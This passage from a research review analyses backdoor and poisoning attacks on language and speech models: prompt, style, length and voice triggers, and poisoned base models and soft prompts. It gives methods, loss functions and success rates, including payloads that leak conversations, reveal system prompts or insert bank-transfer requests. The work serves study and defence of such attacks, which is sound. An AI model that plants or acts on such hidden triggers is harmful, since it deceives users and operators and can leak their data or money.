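Under CSI, near-copies of the trigger cause about as many errors as in an unpoisoned model. The attack also needs far less poisoned data. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 85% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 74% at 0.5%. If those rates refer to the target class and SST-2's two classes are about equal in size, 1% is roughly 35 reviews with the full trigger, plus the near-copies.

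Xie and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that adds the components separately, shows that most of the drop in false triggers comes from negative data augmentation. The comparison in the table therefore overstates the effect of CSI's new parts.

| Attack | ASR, full data | FTR, full data | ASR, few-shot | FTR, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttack | 97.81% | 80.37% | 96.96% | 91.22% |
| With near-copies | 30.66% | 23.47% | 40.41% | 17.18% |
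| With near-copies and atypical examples | 77.33% | 22.51% | 53.33% | 22.32% |
| With near-copies and a leaning prompt | 55.78% | 19.19% | 85.47% | 14.23% |
| With all three | 100% | 13.88% | 100% | 11.95% |

The near-copies account for most of the fall in FTR, and the other two components restore the ASR. The leaning prompt, unlike the choice of atypical examples, helps more when data is scarce. The published table marks the fourth row as having atypical examples and no near-copies, which is probably a misprint, since Xie and colleagues use these results to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the examples. Clean accuracy in these runs was only 75% to 79%, so the figures can be compared with one another but not with those for the 91% models above.

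The leaning prompt also makes CSI's success rates harder to interpret. A prompt that tilts a clean model towards "positive" will cause some errors without any poisoning, but the main results give only one unpoisoned baseline per dataset, even though ProAttack and CSI use different triggers. This hardly matters when the ASR is 100% and the baseline is near 10%, but the prompt alone may account for part of the 74% ASR at the lowest poisoning rate.

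CSI is also harder for the attacker, who needs enough of the training set to train a clean model and pick out the atypical examples. A contributor who can only slip a few dozen rows into someone else's dataset would struggle to do this.

A narrow trigger is harder for testers to detect. A rough guess at the trigger may be enough to set off a fuzzy backdoor, but a model with a precise one responds normally if the guess is wrong by a single word. Rephrasing the question a few times and comparing the answers would therefore probably expose ProAttack but not CSI. More elaborate searches may have the same problem. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that recovers triggers partly from poisoning examples that the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this scanner may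 miss triggers that an attacker has trained not to fire on near misses.

### Triggers that need several keys

A composite trigger fires only when all of its keys are present. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), places the keys in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the input. Training examples that contain only some of the keys keep their normal answers, so a user who happens to type one key gets a normal answer. Xie and colleagues list the paper among the earlier uses of negative data augmentation.

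*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measures how much adding trigger words reduces accidental activation. With one trigger word, 40 to 60 of 5,000 everyday requests (0.8% to 1.2%, depending on the model) set off the backdoor. With four words, about five requests did (0.1%). The attack success rate stayed above 94% in every configuration and rose as the triggers grew longer.

Making the trigger precise did not weaken this attack, but it nearly disabled ProAttack. The difference probably comes from the training examples. This attack's examples demonstrate leaking data, and only the trigger explains why they differ from the rest, whereas ProAttack's examples never show a wrong answer.

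### Developers who create triggers by accident

Some of the best evidence on how far a trigger spreads in larger models comes from inoculation prompting, a training method unrelated to attacks. Developers use it when useful training data also contains behaviour they don't want. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction, which in effect becomes a prompt trigger. They remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

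*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, distinguishes the intended prompt from others. One dataset contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction, among 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on this data, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to "What is your name?" when the question included the formatting instruction. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a method called inoculation. Seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers when the roleplay instruction was absent at test time, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present.

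Other instructions also brought the persona back. Although the models differed only in the random seed used for training, "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some and produced the name up to 90% of the time in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction, could trigger the persona. This is consistent with the models responding more to shared words than to meaning. But when Dubiński and colleagues used a different inoculation prompt, only very close copies of it worked, so the breadth of one trigger doesn't reliably predict the breadth of another.

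The source of the training text also matters. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, again with an inoculation prompt, and then asked it unrelated questions. The exact prompt led to harmful or otherwise misaligned replies 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had no measurable effect.

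In September 2026, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues proposed a remedy much like negative data augmentation in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. Ordinary inoculation puts the same instruction on every example, so the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, sets aside a small group of examples without the bad behaviour and gives them varied prompts instead, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and instructions not to behave badly. The researchers repeated these clean examples, which made up 5% of the data, until they filled 25% of training.

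Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this method on six pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviours, in models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all six cases, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts, including kinds of prompt left out of the training. A separate comparison kept the examples the same and changed only their prompts. On average, giving the clean examples one standard prompt narrowed the trigger, and varied prompts narrowed it further. Examples of the bad behaviour sorted into the clean group by mistake made the trigger broader again, while clean examples left among the inoculated ones did little harm. They tested a fixed list of prompts and did not search for ones that would defeat the method, so other prompts may still bring the behaviour out.

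They also deliberately built a composite trigger, meant to produce the bad behaviour only when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password. The training data included clean examples with wrong passwords. For each pair of behaviours, they tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the correct one, and all of them produced much less of the behaviour than the correct password did. They suggest that an operator could delete the password from incoming requests. This works for a developer who chose the password, but someone who downloads a model with an attacker's backdoor doesn't know what to delete.

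## How does a trigger in the prompt differ from a trigger in the input?

Whether anyone could delete a trigger also depends on which part of the request contains it and who wrote that part. Suppose a forum uses a language model to screen posts. The operator writes the instruction once, and members write the posts. A member who knows of an input trigger can add it to a hateful post to get it past the filter. Members can't add a prompt trigger, because they don't write the instruction. But if the operator happens to choose the trigger wording, the filter lets every hateful post through.

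If 10,000 posts arrive in a week and 500 are hateful, including three written by the attacker, the input trigger lets in those three and the prompt trigger lets in nearly all 500. The prompt trigger does far more harm, but the operator is far more likely to notice it.

| | Input trigger | Prompt trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | in the text that the model has to process | in the instruction, the template or the form of the request |
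| Who supplies it | usually the attacker, one text at a time | usually a developer or user who doesn't know about it |
| What it affects | only the texts that contain it | every text that goes through that prompt |
| How it looks | odd if it is a rare word, less so if it is a sentence or a style | usually like an ordinary request |
| Who suffers | usually the company that runs the model | usually the people who rely on its answers |

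Both of these patterns have exceptions. Anyone who can type a whole request into a public chatbot can supply a prompt trigger on purpose. In one recent attack on speech models, the victim supplies the input trigger just by talking.

### Who sets off the backdoor

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies backdoors by who supplies the trigger. In this classification, when the attacker supplies it, the victim is the model's provider, because the attack damages the provider's reputation or makes its AI agents do something harmful. When users supply it by typing a common word they would use anyway, such as "Trump", they are the victims, because they receive propaganda or misinformation without knowing why.

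Targeted misinformation mostly needs triggers that users supply, because an attacker who has to type the trigger will be the only one to read the false answer unless the system passes it on. Some systems do, such as assistants that draft replies to customers. An attacker can trigger the backdoor in one of these with a single email, and the false text may reach many other people.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, make a similar distinction between users who collude with the attacker and users who don't. They count the company that deploys the model as a victim in both cases, because it unknowingly trained on poisoned data. But in Wang and colleagues' user-triggered scenario, the provider itself may have planted the backdoor, so knowing who supplies the trigger isn't enough to identify the victims.

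### How odd the text looks

Xie and colleagues measured how much four attacks disturb the film reviews in SST-2. BToP and Notable are dirty-label attacks that insert rare words or phrases, while ProAttack and CSI use a prompt as the trigger. Lower values are better for the attacker in the first two rows, and higher values are better in the last row.

| Measure | ProAttack (prompt) | CSI (prompt) | BToP (words) | Notable (words) |
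|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added perplexity | 9.47 | 12.25 | 72.59 | 365.91 |
| Added grammar errors | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Similarity to the original text | 81.52 | 81.52 | 79.66 | 79.62 |

Both prompt triggers are much more predictable to a language model than the inserted words. But ProAttack does slightly worse than BToP on grammar. This may be because a question followed by a blank, a colon and a review is not a well-formed sentence. Only CSI does better than both word-based attacks on every measure.

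These figures compare ordinary questions with rare words, so they don't prove that input triggers have to look odd. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested two input triggers against ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a text more surprising. ONION flagged 78.5% to 83% of texts containing the string "cf", 8% to 10% of texts containing the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and 1.5% to 3% of clean texts. The sentence is unrelated to most of the texts around it, but none of its words is strange enough to stand out.

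### Poisoning only the instructions

Xu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of the two kinds of trigger. In their scenario, an attacker contributes to a crowdsourced instruction dataset of the kind organisations use for instruction tuning. The attacker replaces the instruction on about 1% of the training examples, choosing only examples that already have the target label, without changing the texts or labels.

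ChatGPT wrote replacement instructions that fit each task. For film reviews, the ordinary instruction asks whether the review is positive, while the replacement asks for an honest opinion of the review.

The victim model was FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model that comes in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The table compares the rewritten instruction with BITE, the input trigger with the highest average. BITE adds words that correlate with the target label.

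| Dataset | Poisoned examples | ASR, BITE | ASR, rewritten instruction | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69 | 53.84% | 99.31% | 95.61% | 95.57% |
| HateSpeech (forum posts) | 77 | 70.96% | 94.53% | 92.10% | 92.25% |
| Tweet Emotion (four emotions) | 32 | 45.50% | 88.49% | 84.45% | 85.08% |
| TREC (six question types) | 49 | 13.57% | 99.12% | 97.20% | 97.00% |
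| Average | | 45.97% | 95.36% | | |

The attack works on the same principle as ProAttack but poisons far less data. On SST-2, ProAttack's main experiment poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 training examples, while this attack poisoned 69 of the same set.

BITE's average is low largely because of its score on TREC, where another input trigger, an unusual sentence structure, reached 58.72%. Taking the best input trigger on each dataset would raise the average to about 57%, still far below 95%. The paper gives no attack rate for an unpoisoned model. On the forum posts, three otherwise weak attacks all score 35% to 36%, so ordinary errors may account for roughly that much of every figure in that row.

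The bigger limitation is that every attack in this comparison kept the labels correct. With false labels, input triggers had long come close to 100%. In tests by Xie and colleagues, BToP and Notable scored between 90% and 100% on three datasets and two models, though with 10% of the data poisoned. The poisoning rate also matters. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments described earlier, which also poisoned 10% of the data, an input trigger did about as well even with correct labels.

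So an attacker who can alter only 1% of the examples and must keep the labels correct does much better by changing the instruction. These results don't suggest that an attacker who can change labels would gain much from changing the instruction, apart from being harder to notice.

### Do models pay more attention to instructions?

Xu and colleagues conjecture that the attack works so well because instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions than to the texts that follow. Their results offer mixed support for this. They tried several triggers in both the instruction and the text, and the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the four datasets.

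| Trigger | In the text | Inserted into the instruction | In place of the whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 17.07% | 22.83% | not tested |
| "I watched this 3D movie" | 21.19% | 35.64% | 65.59% |
| Biblical style | 17.31% | not tested | 88.09% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 45.87% | not tested | 85.76% |

The large gains come from replacing the whole instruction. Moving an unchanged trigger from the text to the instruction has a smaller or less consistent effect. Rare words gain only about six points, and the sentence about the film gains 14 points on average but does better on two datasets and worse on the other two. If attention were the main reason for the gains, the move alone should make a trigger much stronger.

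A simpler explanation, close to the shortcut account of ProAttack, is that the replacement instruction is a fixed string. Nearly every example in these datasets has the same instruction, and the replacement differs from it in most of its words and appears with only one label. Reviews rewritten in Biblical style are all different, so the model has to learn to recognise the style.

Two other results fit this explanation. An irrelevant instruction about the chances of getting a PhD averaged 80.43%, though only 27.58% on tweets. Swapping one word of the ordinary instruction for a synonym averaged 12.40%, the lowest of all the attacks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the synonym version was too similar to the original for the model to learn the difference. This low result also contradicts their broader claim that instruction attacks of every type consistently beat input attacks.

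Later experiments tested the trigger's position, which is related to the conjecture, but they didn't measure attention. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) put a three-word phrase in different parts of the text given to FLAN-T5. The phrase worked best at the start or end, less well just after the tenth word, and poorly at random positions. All of these positions are in the input, so a preference for instructions can't explain the differences.

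*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compared a trigger inside the user's instruction with the same trigger added at the end. Qwen and Llama models trained with the trigger only at the end barely responded when it appeared inside the instruction. Models trained with it at random positions responded in both cases. Three Gemma models trained with the trigger at the end did respond to it inside the instruction, refusing 44%, 84% and 89% of those requests. But when other models were trained on the Gemma models' outputs, none of them responded to the trigger inside the instruction. Where a trigger works seems to depend largely on where it appeared in the training examples, with some variation between model families.

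### Reuse, transfer and persistence

An instruction doesn't depend on the text below it, so an attacker can use the same one for many tasks. Xu and colleagues used the instruction they had made for film reviews to poison the other three datasets. On TREC, the model received an instruction about reviews followed by a factual question, and it still learned to classify the question as about an abbreviation. On all three datasets, the reused instruction had a higher ASR than the best input trigger. This would be expected if a trigger only has to be distinctive.

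They also tested whether the backdoor would work on tasks the attacker had never poisoned. They took the most successful backdoored model for each of the four datasets and ran it with the trigger on 15 new datasets. These covered six kinds of task, including working out what a pronoun refers to and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model that had learned to answer "yes" about film reviews might then wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another.

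Xu and colleagues report high success rates on these new tasks, but they count every answer that matches the original target label, even when that label is correct. This overstates the backdoor's effect on tasks where the target, such as "yes", is sometimes the right answer, because the model would have given some of those answers without a backdoor. The problem largely disappears when the target is a word that would never be a correct answer in the new task, such as "abbreviation".

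Input triggers can also transfer between datasets, although Xu and colleagues say they can't. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* found that a phrase at the start or end of a review also worked on sentiment datasets the attacker hadn't poisoned. Those datasets all shared one task, however, while the 15 that Xu and colleagues used covered more than one.

The backdoor also survived further training. Companies often download a model and fine-tune it on their own data, so Xu and colleagues trained each of the four backdoored models on each of the other three datasets. The average ASR fell from 97% to 92%. They describe this as no significant decrease, but some drops were larger. Training on forum posts reduced the film-review backdoor from 99.31% to 78.90%, and training on film reviews reduced the tweet backdoor from 88.49% to 73.89%. The new data presumably contained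 no examples of the trigger instruction with a different label, so little in it would have weakened the connection between the instruction and the target label.

Larger models were sometimes easier to poison. With the same number of poisoned examples, the two largest versions of FLAN-T5 usually had a higher ASR than the three smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also more likely to follow bad ones. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters didn't fit this pattern, with an ASR of 96.5% on film reviews, 83.3% on forum posts and 84.4% on tweets, all lower than FLAN-T5's. This may be because Xu and colleagues poisoned it with LoRA, which also weakened ProAttack in some of the experiments described earlier.

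Most of these results concern labels. In a smaller test, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced one of two fixed hostile sentences, or a fixed string of random-looking characters, 93% to 96% of the time. The radiology backdoor also produced a stock answer. Xu and colleagues say they did not explore open-ended writing.

### Writing style

An operator who learned of a poisoned instruction could find and delete it. But several attacks from 2026 have no fixed string to search for, because the trigger is a property of the whole text or conversation.

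Wei and colleagues use writing style as the trigger. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a backdoored model, and a company uses it to build a customer-support assistant. The attacker then submits a ticket with a few sentences in the style of the Bible. In its summary or draft reply, the assistant includes a line recommending the attacker's website, and staff may forward that line to customers or save it for later use. The attacker supplies this input trigger, but it misleads the company's staff and customers.

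The researchers fine-tuned four open models on general instructions, poisoning 20% of the examples, and tested them on 200 support tickets. The models had seen no such tickets during this fine-tuning. When the trigger was Biblical style, the added line appeared in 97% to 100% of replies to triggered tickets and 1% to 2.5% of replies to ordinary ones.

Wei and colleagues call their style triggers imperceptible. ONION flagged none of the Biblical texts, but a person would surely notice a support ticket written in that style. Styles that people use at work are less conspicuous but less precise. A step-by-step style worked 86.5% to 100% of the time, but on one model the backdoor also fired on 36.5% of ordinary tickets. The worst false positive rate for legal style was 73.5%.

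The method also requires control over training. With ordinary training on poisoned data, Shakespearean style worked only 11% of the time on LLaMA-3.1. Changing the loss function to reward the model directly for producing the added line raised the figure to 94%. These tests used general instructions, not support tickets. Someone who could only slip examples into another developer's dataset couldn't change the loss function.

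*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses emotional style as the trigger instead. An angry customer could presumably set off such a backdoor without the attacker's help, which would move it into the user-triggered group.

### Length

Wen and colleagues use the length of the request as the trigger. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, along with each token's position, which it needs to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The positions also reveal how long the text is. The attacker picks texts that are naturally long enough and gives them a false label, which is dirty-label poisoning with no added words.

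The trigger had three versions, which fire above a certain length, within a range of lengths or at one exact length. On news classification, all three exceeded a 96% attack success rate (ASR) on four recent open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. The unpoisoned baseline was 25%, because the ASR calculation included texts from all four news categories. Accuracy on texts outside the trigger range hardly changed. With only 90 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 91.43%. Across model sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, the ASR stayed close to 100%.

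A backdoored model might have learned some feature of long articles other than their length. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length of 90, and changed only the position numbers the model received.

| Change to the position numbers | Share of short texts given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 or 80 to every position | 24.2% |
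| Double the distance between tokens | 81.7% |
| Triple the distance between tokens | 100% |

The words were the same in every row, but the model gave the attacker's label when the tokens seemed to be further apart, as they would be in a longer text. The spacing of positions therefore triggers the backdoor.

The length of an ordinary conversation can act as a trigger. In one experiment, the payload was a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced the command with the correct contents in 1% of trials when the conversation was shorter than 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% above that, though the last figure comes from only 32 trials. Users who kept talking would eventually activate the trigger themselves, and their own conversations would leak if software ran the model's commands without asking for approval.

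The boundary is blurred, like the loose wording triggers in the previous section. Wen and colleagues trained another model to reveal its system prompt at 64 tokens or more, but it did so in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. After fine-tuning on news classification, this backdoor worked about 40% of the time, so it weakened more than most of Xu and colleagues' backdoors did under further training. The models and payloads differ too much for a fair comparison, but persistence clearly varies between prompt backdoors.

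*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a related attack whose trigger is the number of turns in a conversation instead of its tokens. The attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the code that calculates the training loss. Filters that inspect or paraphrase the user's words would have no trigger to detect or disrupt, because those words don't activate the backdoor.

### Who is speaking

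Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made a person's natural voice the trigger in models that process speech. They first trained each model to tell speakers apart, then trained it on recordings of one target speaker with altered transcripts and recordings of other people with normal transcripts. Two minutes of the target's real speech were enough when they added 18 minutes of cloned speech.

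The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the payload replaced the transcript of whatever she said with a fixed phrase. On recordings that were not in the training data, this happened 90.2% of the time with Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, and 97% of the time with Parakeet, a model from Nvidia. For other speakers, the rates were 1.7% and 0%. With four other target voices, the backdoor worked less often on Whisper, between 49.9% and 67.7% of the time. For one of these voices, it also fired on 10.9% of recordings from the people who sounded most like the target.

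When the trigger is the victim's voice, it is part of the input, but the victim supplies it just by speaking, and the attacker needs no access once the system is in use. Checking the transcript for suspicious words won't reveal the trigger, because the transcript doesn't record whose voice it was.

In another version, the model ended the target's transcript with an added request for a $5,000 bank transfer. Whisper did this for 93.2% of her recordings. Krčo and colleagues passed some of those transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent. The agents, which had no backdoor, acted on what looked like the user's own request.

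A third payload comes closer to targeted misinformation. The model transcribed the target's words but added or removed a "not", so "I did approve the payment" could become "I did not approve the payment". Unlike a stock phrase, the false statement depends on what the person said. The attack worked on 35% of suitable recordings, compared with 3.4% for an unpoisoned model. It also made transcription less accurate for everyone, raising the share of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%. A company would probably notice that before releasing the model.

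Further training on ordinary speech nearly eliminated the fixed-phrase backdoor from Whisper. For the two target voices tested, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.3% or less, even when the new data contained no recordings of the target. The backdoor persisted more in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that handles both speech and text. Training on the same ordinary speech that had worked for Whisper reduced the backdoor's average success rate only from about 46% to 32%.

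## Can a shared base model or a learned prompt carry the backdoor?

A backdoor that survives further training lets an attacker poison one model and reach everyone who builds on it. Researchers developed several attacks around this idea in 2022 and 2023, when prompt-based learning was still new. The trigger in these attacks is a word or phrase in the input text, whereas in ProAttack it is the prompt itself. Some of the attacks put the backdoor in a shared model, where it persists when someone uses a prompt to adapt the model into a classifier. Others put it in a learned prompt.

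The difference matters to anyone trying to remove the backdoor. For example, the forum operator might suspect that the filter for hateful posts has a backdoor and replace its prompt.

| | Prompt as trigger (ProAttack) | Prompt as route (BToP, Notable) | Prompt as container (PPT, PoisonPrompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the backdoor sits | the classifier's weights | the base model's weights | the learned prompt |
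| What sets it off | an ordinary-looking question | a rare word in the post | a rare word or phrase in the post |
| After the operator changes the prompt | it is still there, but a sufficiently different prompt won't set it off | it usually still works | it is gone |

These attacks are relevant to misinformation mainly because the poisoned classifier may be a fake-news detector, as it was in one of BToP's tests. None of the attacks makes a model generate false text.

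### A base model that passes the backdoor on

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces BToP, in which the attacker publishes a backdoored language model without knowing what anyone will use it for. The attacker can't tie a trigger to a label such as "harmless", because the later task may not have that label, so BToP ties each trigger to a fixed vector at the blank.

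To do this, the attacker takes RoBERTa-large and continues its usual gap-filling training on 30,000 ordinary sentences. A second term in the loss handles the triggers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\lVert F(x, t_i) - v_i \rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the ordinary word-prediction loss, $D$ is the set of sentences and $K = 6$ is the number of triggers. $F(x, t_i)$ is the vector the model computes for the blank when sentence $x$ contains trigger $t_i$, and $v_i$ is the vector the attacker picked for that trigger. The second term shrinks as the two vectors get closer, so the model learns to produce $v_i$ for $t_i$ regardless of the rest of the sentence.

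The finished classifier compares this vector with the stored vectors of the label words. Suppose, for simplicity, that vectors have only four numbers, with (0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1) for "great" and (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) for "terrible". A trigger that forces the blank's vector to (1, −1, 1, −1) gives "great" a score of 0.8 and "terrible" a score of −0.5, so the review is classified as positive. Another trigger forces the opposite vector, (−1, 1, −1, 1), which reverses the sign of both scores, so the review is classified as negative. The attacker could have picked both vectors before anyone chose these label words.

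BToP's six vectors, each with 1,024 numbers, form three opposite pairs of this kind. In a two-class task, the two triggers in each pair should therefore give different labels. This is only approximate, since real models also add a constant to each word's score and the developer's own training moves the vectors a little. The attacker has to submit a few texts to the finished classifier to learn which trigger gives which label.

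Xu, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers from the backdoored model on clean data for six tasks, including the detection of fake news, fake reviews and hateful tweets. They used four templates for each task and 16 examples per class for most tasks, but 64 for fake news and fake reviews. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 98.1% and 100%, and clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower on average than with an unaltered RoBERTa. They counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changed a correct answer, so an attacker who picked one trigger without testing it would succeed less often. Using 128 training examples per class barely weakened the attack.

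### Was ordinary fine-tuning safer?

Prompt-based learning passes the backdoor on because it reuses the part of the model that the attacker altered. The model fills in the blank as it did in its original training, and the developer's few examples hardly change how it does so. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new output layer that takes a different vector as its input, the one for a special marker at the start of the text. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved this vector far from its original position, which should break many links between particular words and the output.

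The evidence comes from a separate experiment, a search of an unaltered RoBERTa for short phrases that happened to mislead it. Many of the phrases looked like leftover web page text, such as button labels. The best set changed 49.9% of the correct answers given by prompt-based classifiers. Phrases from a comparable search aimed at ordinary fine-tuning changed 2.9% to 14.6% of answers, depending on the task, and random words changed nearly as many.

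Nobody had planted those phrases, so the result concerns accidental weaknesses. Xu, Chen and colleagues did not test BToP's own triggers on classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning, although they had adapted BToP from a 2021 attack on such classifiers. A deliberately planted backdoor might well have survived, and one from another team did a year later.

### Aiming at the answer words

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, tested BToP with handwritten prompts and with prompts found by automatic search. They compared BToP with their own attack, Notable, after training each backdoored model on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

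| Dataset | BToP, handwritten prompt | BToP, searched prompt | Notable, handwritten prompt | Notable, searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 80.1% | 15.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| Twitter (toxic posts) | 93.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

On BoolQ, the searched prompt nearly disabled BToP, since an unpoisoned BERT already scores 9.3%. Notable hardly changed.

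Notable ties the trigger to real words that people tend to use as answers, such as "Yes" and "Good", rather than to arbitrary vectors. The attacker starts with five common answer words, uses a search to add 25 more that predict a class well, and then trains the model to favour these words whenever the trigger appears. The poisoned examples come from restaurant and shop reviews and a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and contain no prompt. A developer can later choose any template, and the backdoor should work as long as the verbalizer uses words on the list or words close to them.

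Broadening the list greatly increased the ASR. It was 70.1% on Twitter with only the common words and 67.8% on IMDB with only the searched words. The combined list raised both to at least 99.9%.

Mei and colleagues explain Notable's advantage differently. They argue that BToP changes the model's embeddings, the stored vectors for individual words, while Notable changes the encoder, the layers that relate words to one another. When they froze the encoder during poisoning, Notable's ASR fell to between 13.7% and 35%, and freezing the embeddings made almost no difference. So Notable needs to change the encoder. But BToP's loss also acts on a vector that the encoder computes, and they didn't repeat the freezing test on BToP. Notable's use of real answer words as targets may explain as much of the gap.

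Mei and colleagues also trained classifiers from the backdoored model without any prompt. Eight triggers all worked at least 98.5% of the time on three datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't protect against this kind of backdoor, at least in BERT. Notable targets only classifiers, and they left text generation to later work.

### Hiding the backdoor in a learned prompt

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *PPT* that a soft prompt can carry the backdoor while the model stays frozen. A developer can avoid a poisoned base model by downloading BERT from a trusted source and checking that the file is genuine, but this doesn't protect against a poisoned soft prompt that someone else trained.

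The attacker inserts a rare word into some training texts, gives them the target label and trains 20 prompt vectors on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{poison}}}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x \oplus \Delta;\theta) \neq t)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers in the soft prompt, which are the only ones that training may change. The first term makes the prompt do its advertised job. In the second, $\Delta$ is the trigger word, $t$ is the attacker's label, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 whenever the model fails to give that label and 0 when it does. Unlike ProAttack's objective, this one directly rewards wrong answers. (Gradient descent can't work on a count of failures, which changes in jumps, so the actual training presumably used a smooth loss in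 its place.)

Du and colleagues tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on eight datasets, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack success rate was at least 99.19% in every case. Clean accuracy fell by no more than about one point on the six single-text datasets, which cover sentiment, toxic language and spam. On the two sentence-pair tasks, T5's clean accuracy fell further, from 92.53% to 81.36% on one and from 76.53% to 70.76% on the other.

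A single prompt vector was enough for an ASR of 99%. Du and colleagues also put five backdoors into one prompt, each with its own trigger word and label, and all of them worked at least 99% of the time on average. T5's accuracy on the original task fell from 55.11% to 41.99%, although they write that this did no damage to the task. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set (about 300 of 60,000 examples) still gave good results. At 0.3%, the ASR was 99.2% for T5, 86.4% for BERT and 21.3% for RoBERTa.

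### BadPrompt and PoisonPrompt

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, used far less data, 16 examples per class. They imagine a developer who sends a small dataset to a service provider and gets back a trained prompt model. The attack's training objective adjusts the language model's weights as well as the prompt, though people often describe BadPrompt as an attack on the prompt alone. The backdoor could be in either, so using the prompt with a clean copy of the base model might remove it.

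BadPrompt chooses its triggers carefully because a few badly chosen poisoned examples can ruin a classifier trained on only 32 examples. Its candidate triggers are words from target-class texts that strongly indicate that class to a clean model. It discards candidates that resemble texts of other classes and learns which of the rest suits each text. With two poisoned examples, the ASR exceeded 97% on three of the five datasets. Two older attacks had a higher ASR in the same tests but reduced accuracy on the two-class tasks to about 50%, which is chance.

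Like CSI's leaning prompts, BadPrompt's triggers probably shift an unpoisoned classifier's predictions too, so some of the measured success may come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, returned to a frozen model and extended the attack to prompts made of words. Their method alternates between adjusting the prompt, so that it does its task and responds to the current trigger, and searching for a trigger that works better with that prompt. They tested it on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B, poisoning 5% of the data.

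PoisonPrompt's payload also differs from PPT's. It makes the model fill the blank with words from a target list that excludes all the label words. A tester who sees such a word knows the attack has worked, but a classifier that reads only the label words would ignore it and choose among those instead. The published ASR therefore doesn't measure how often the final label would be wrong.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Datasets | ASR | Clean accuracy |
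|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | base model | 6, few-shot | 98.1–100% | 75.2–88.9%; 0.9 points lower on average |
| Notable | base model | 6 | 90.8–100% | 61.4–93.9%; at most 1.8 points lower |
| PPT | soft prompt | 8 | 99.2–100% | 54.2–100%; up to 11 points lower on T5, about 1 elsewhere |
| BadPrompt | soft prompt and model | 5, few-shot | 89.4–99.2% | 85.0–92.2% |
| PoisonPrompt | soft or worded prompt | 6 | over 90% | less than 10 points lower |

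The rows can't be ranked against each other because the five papers use different models and count successes differently. PoisonPrompt's range includes accuracy losses of several points, which might lead a developer to pick another prompt. Yao and colleagues found that soft prompts lost less accuracy than ones made of words and generally had a higher ASR.

### What limits a poisoned prompt

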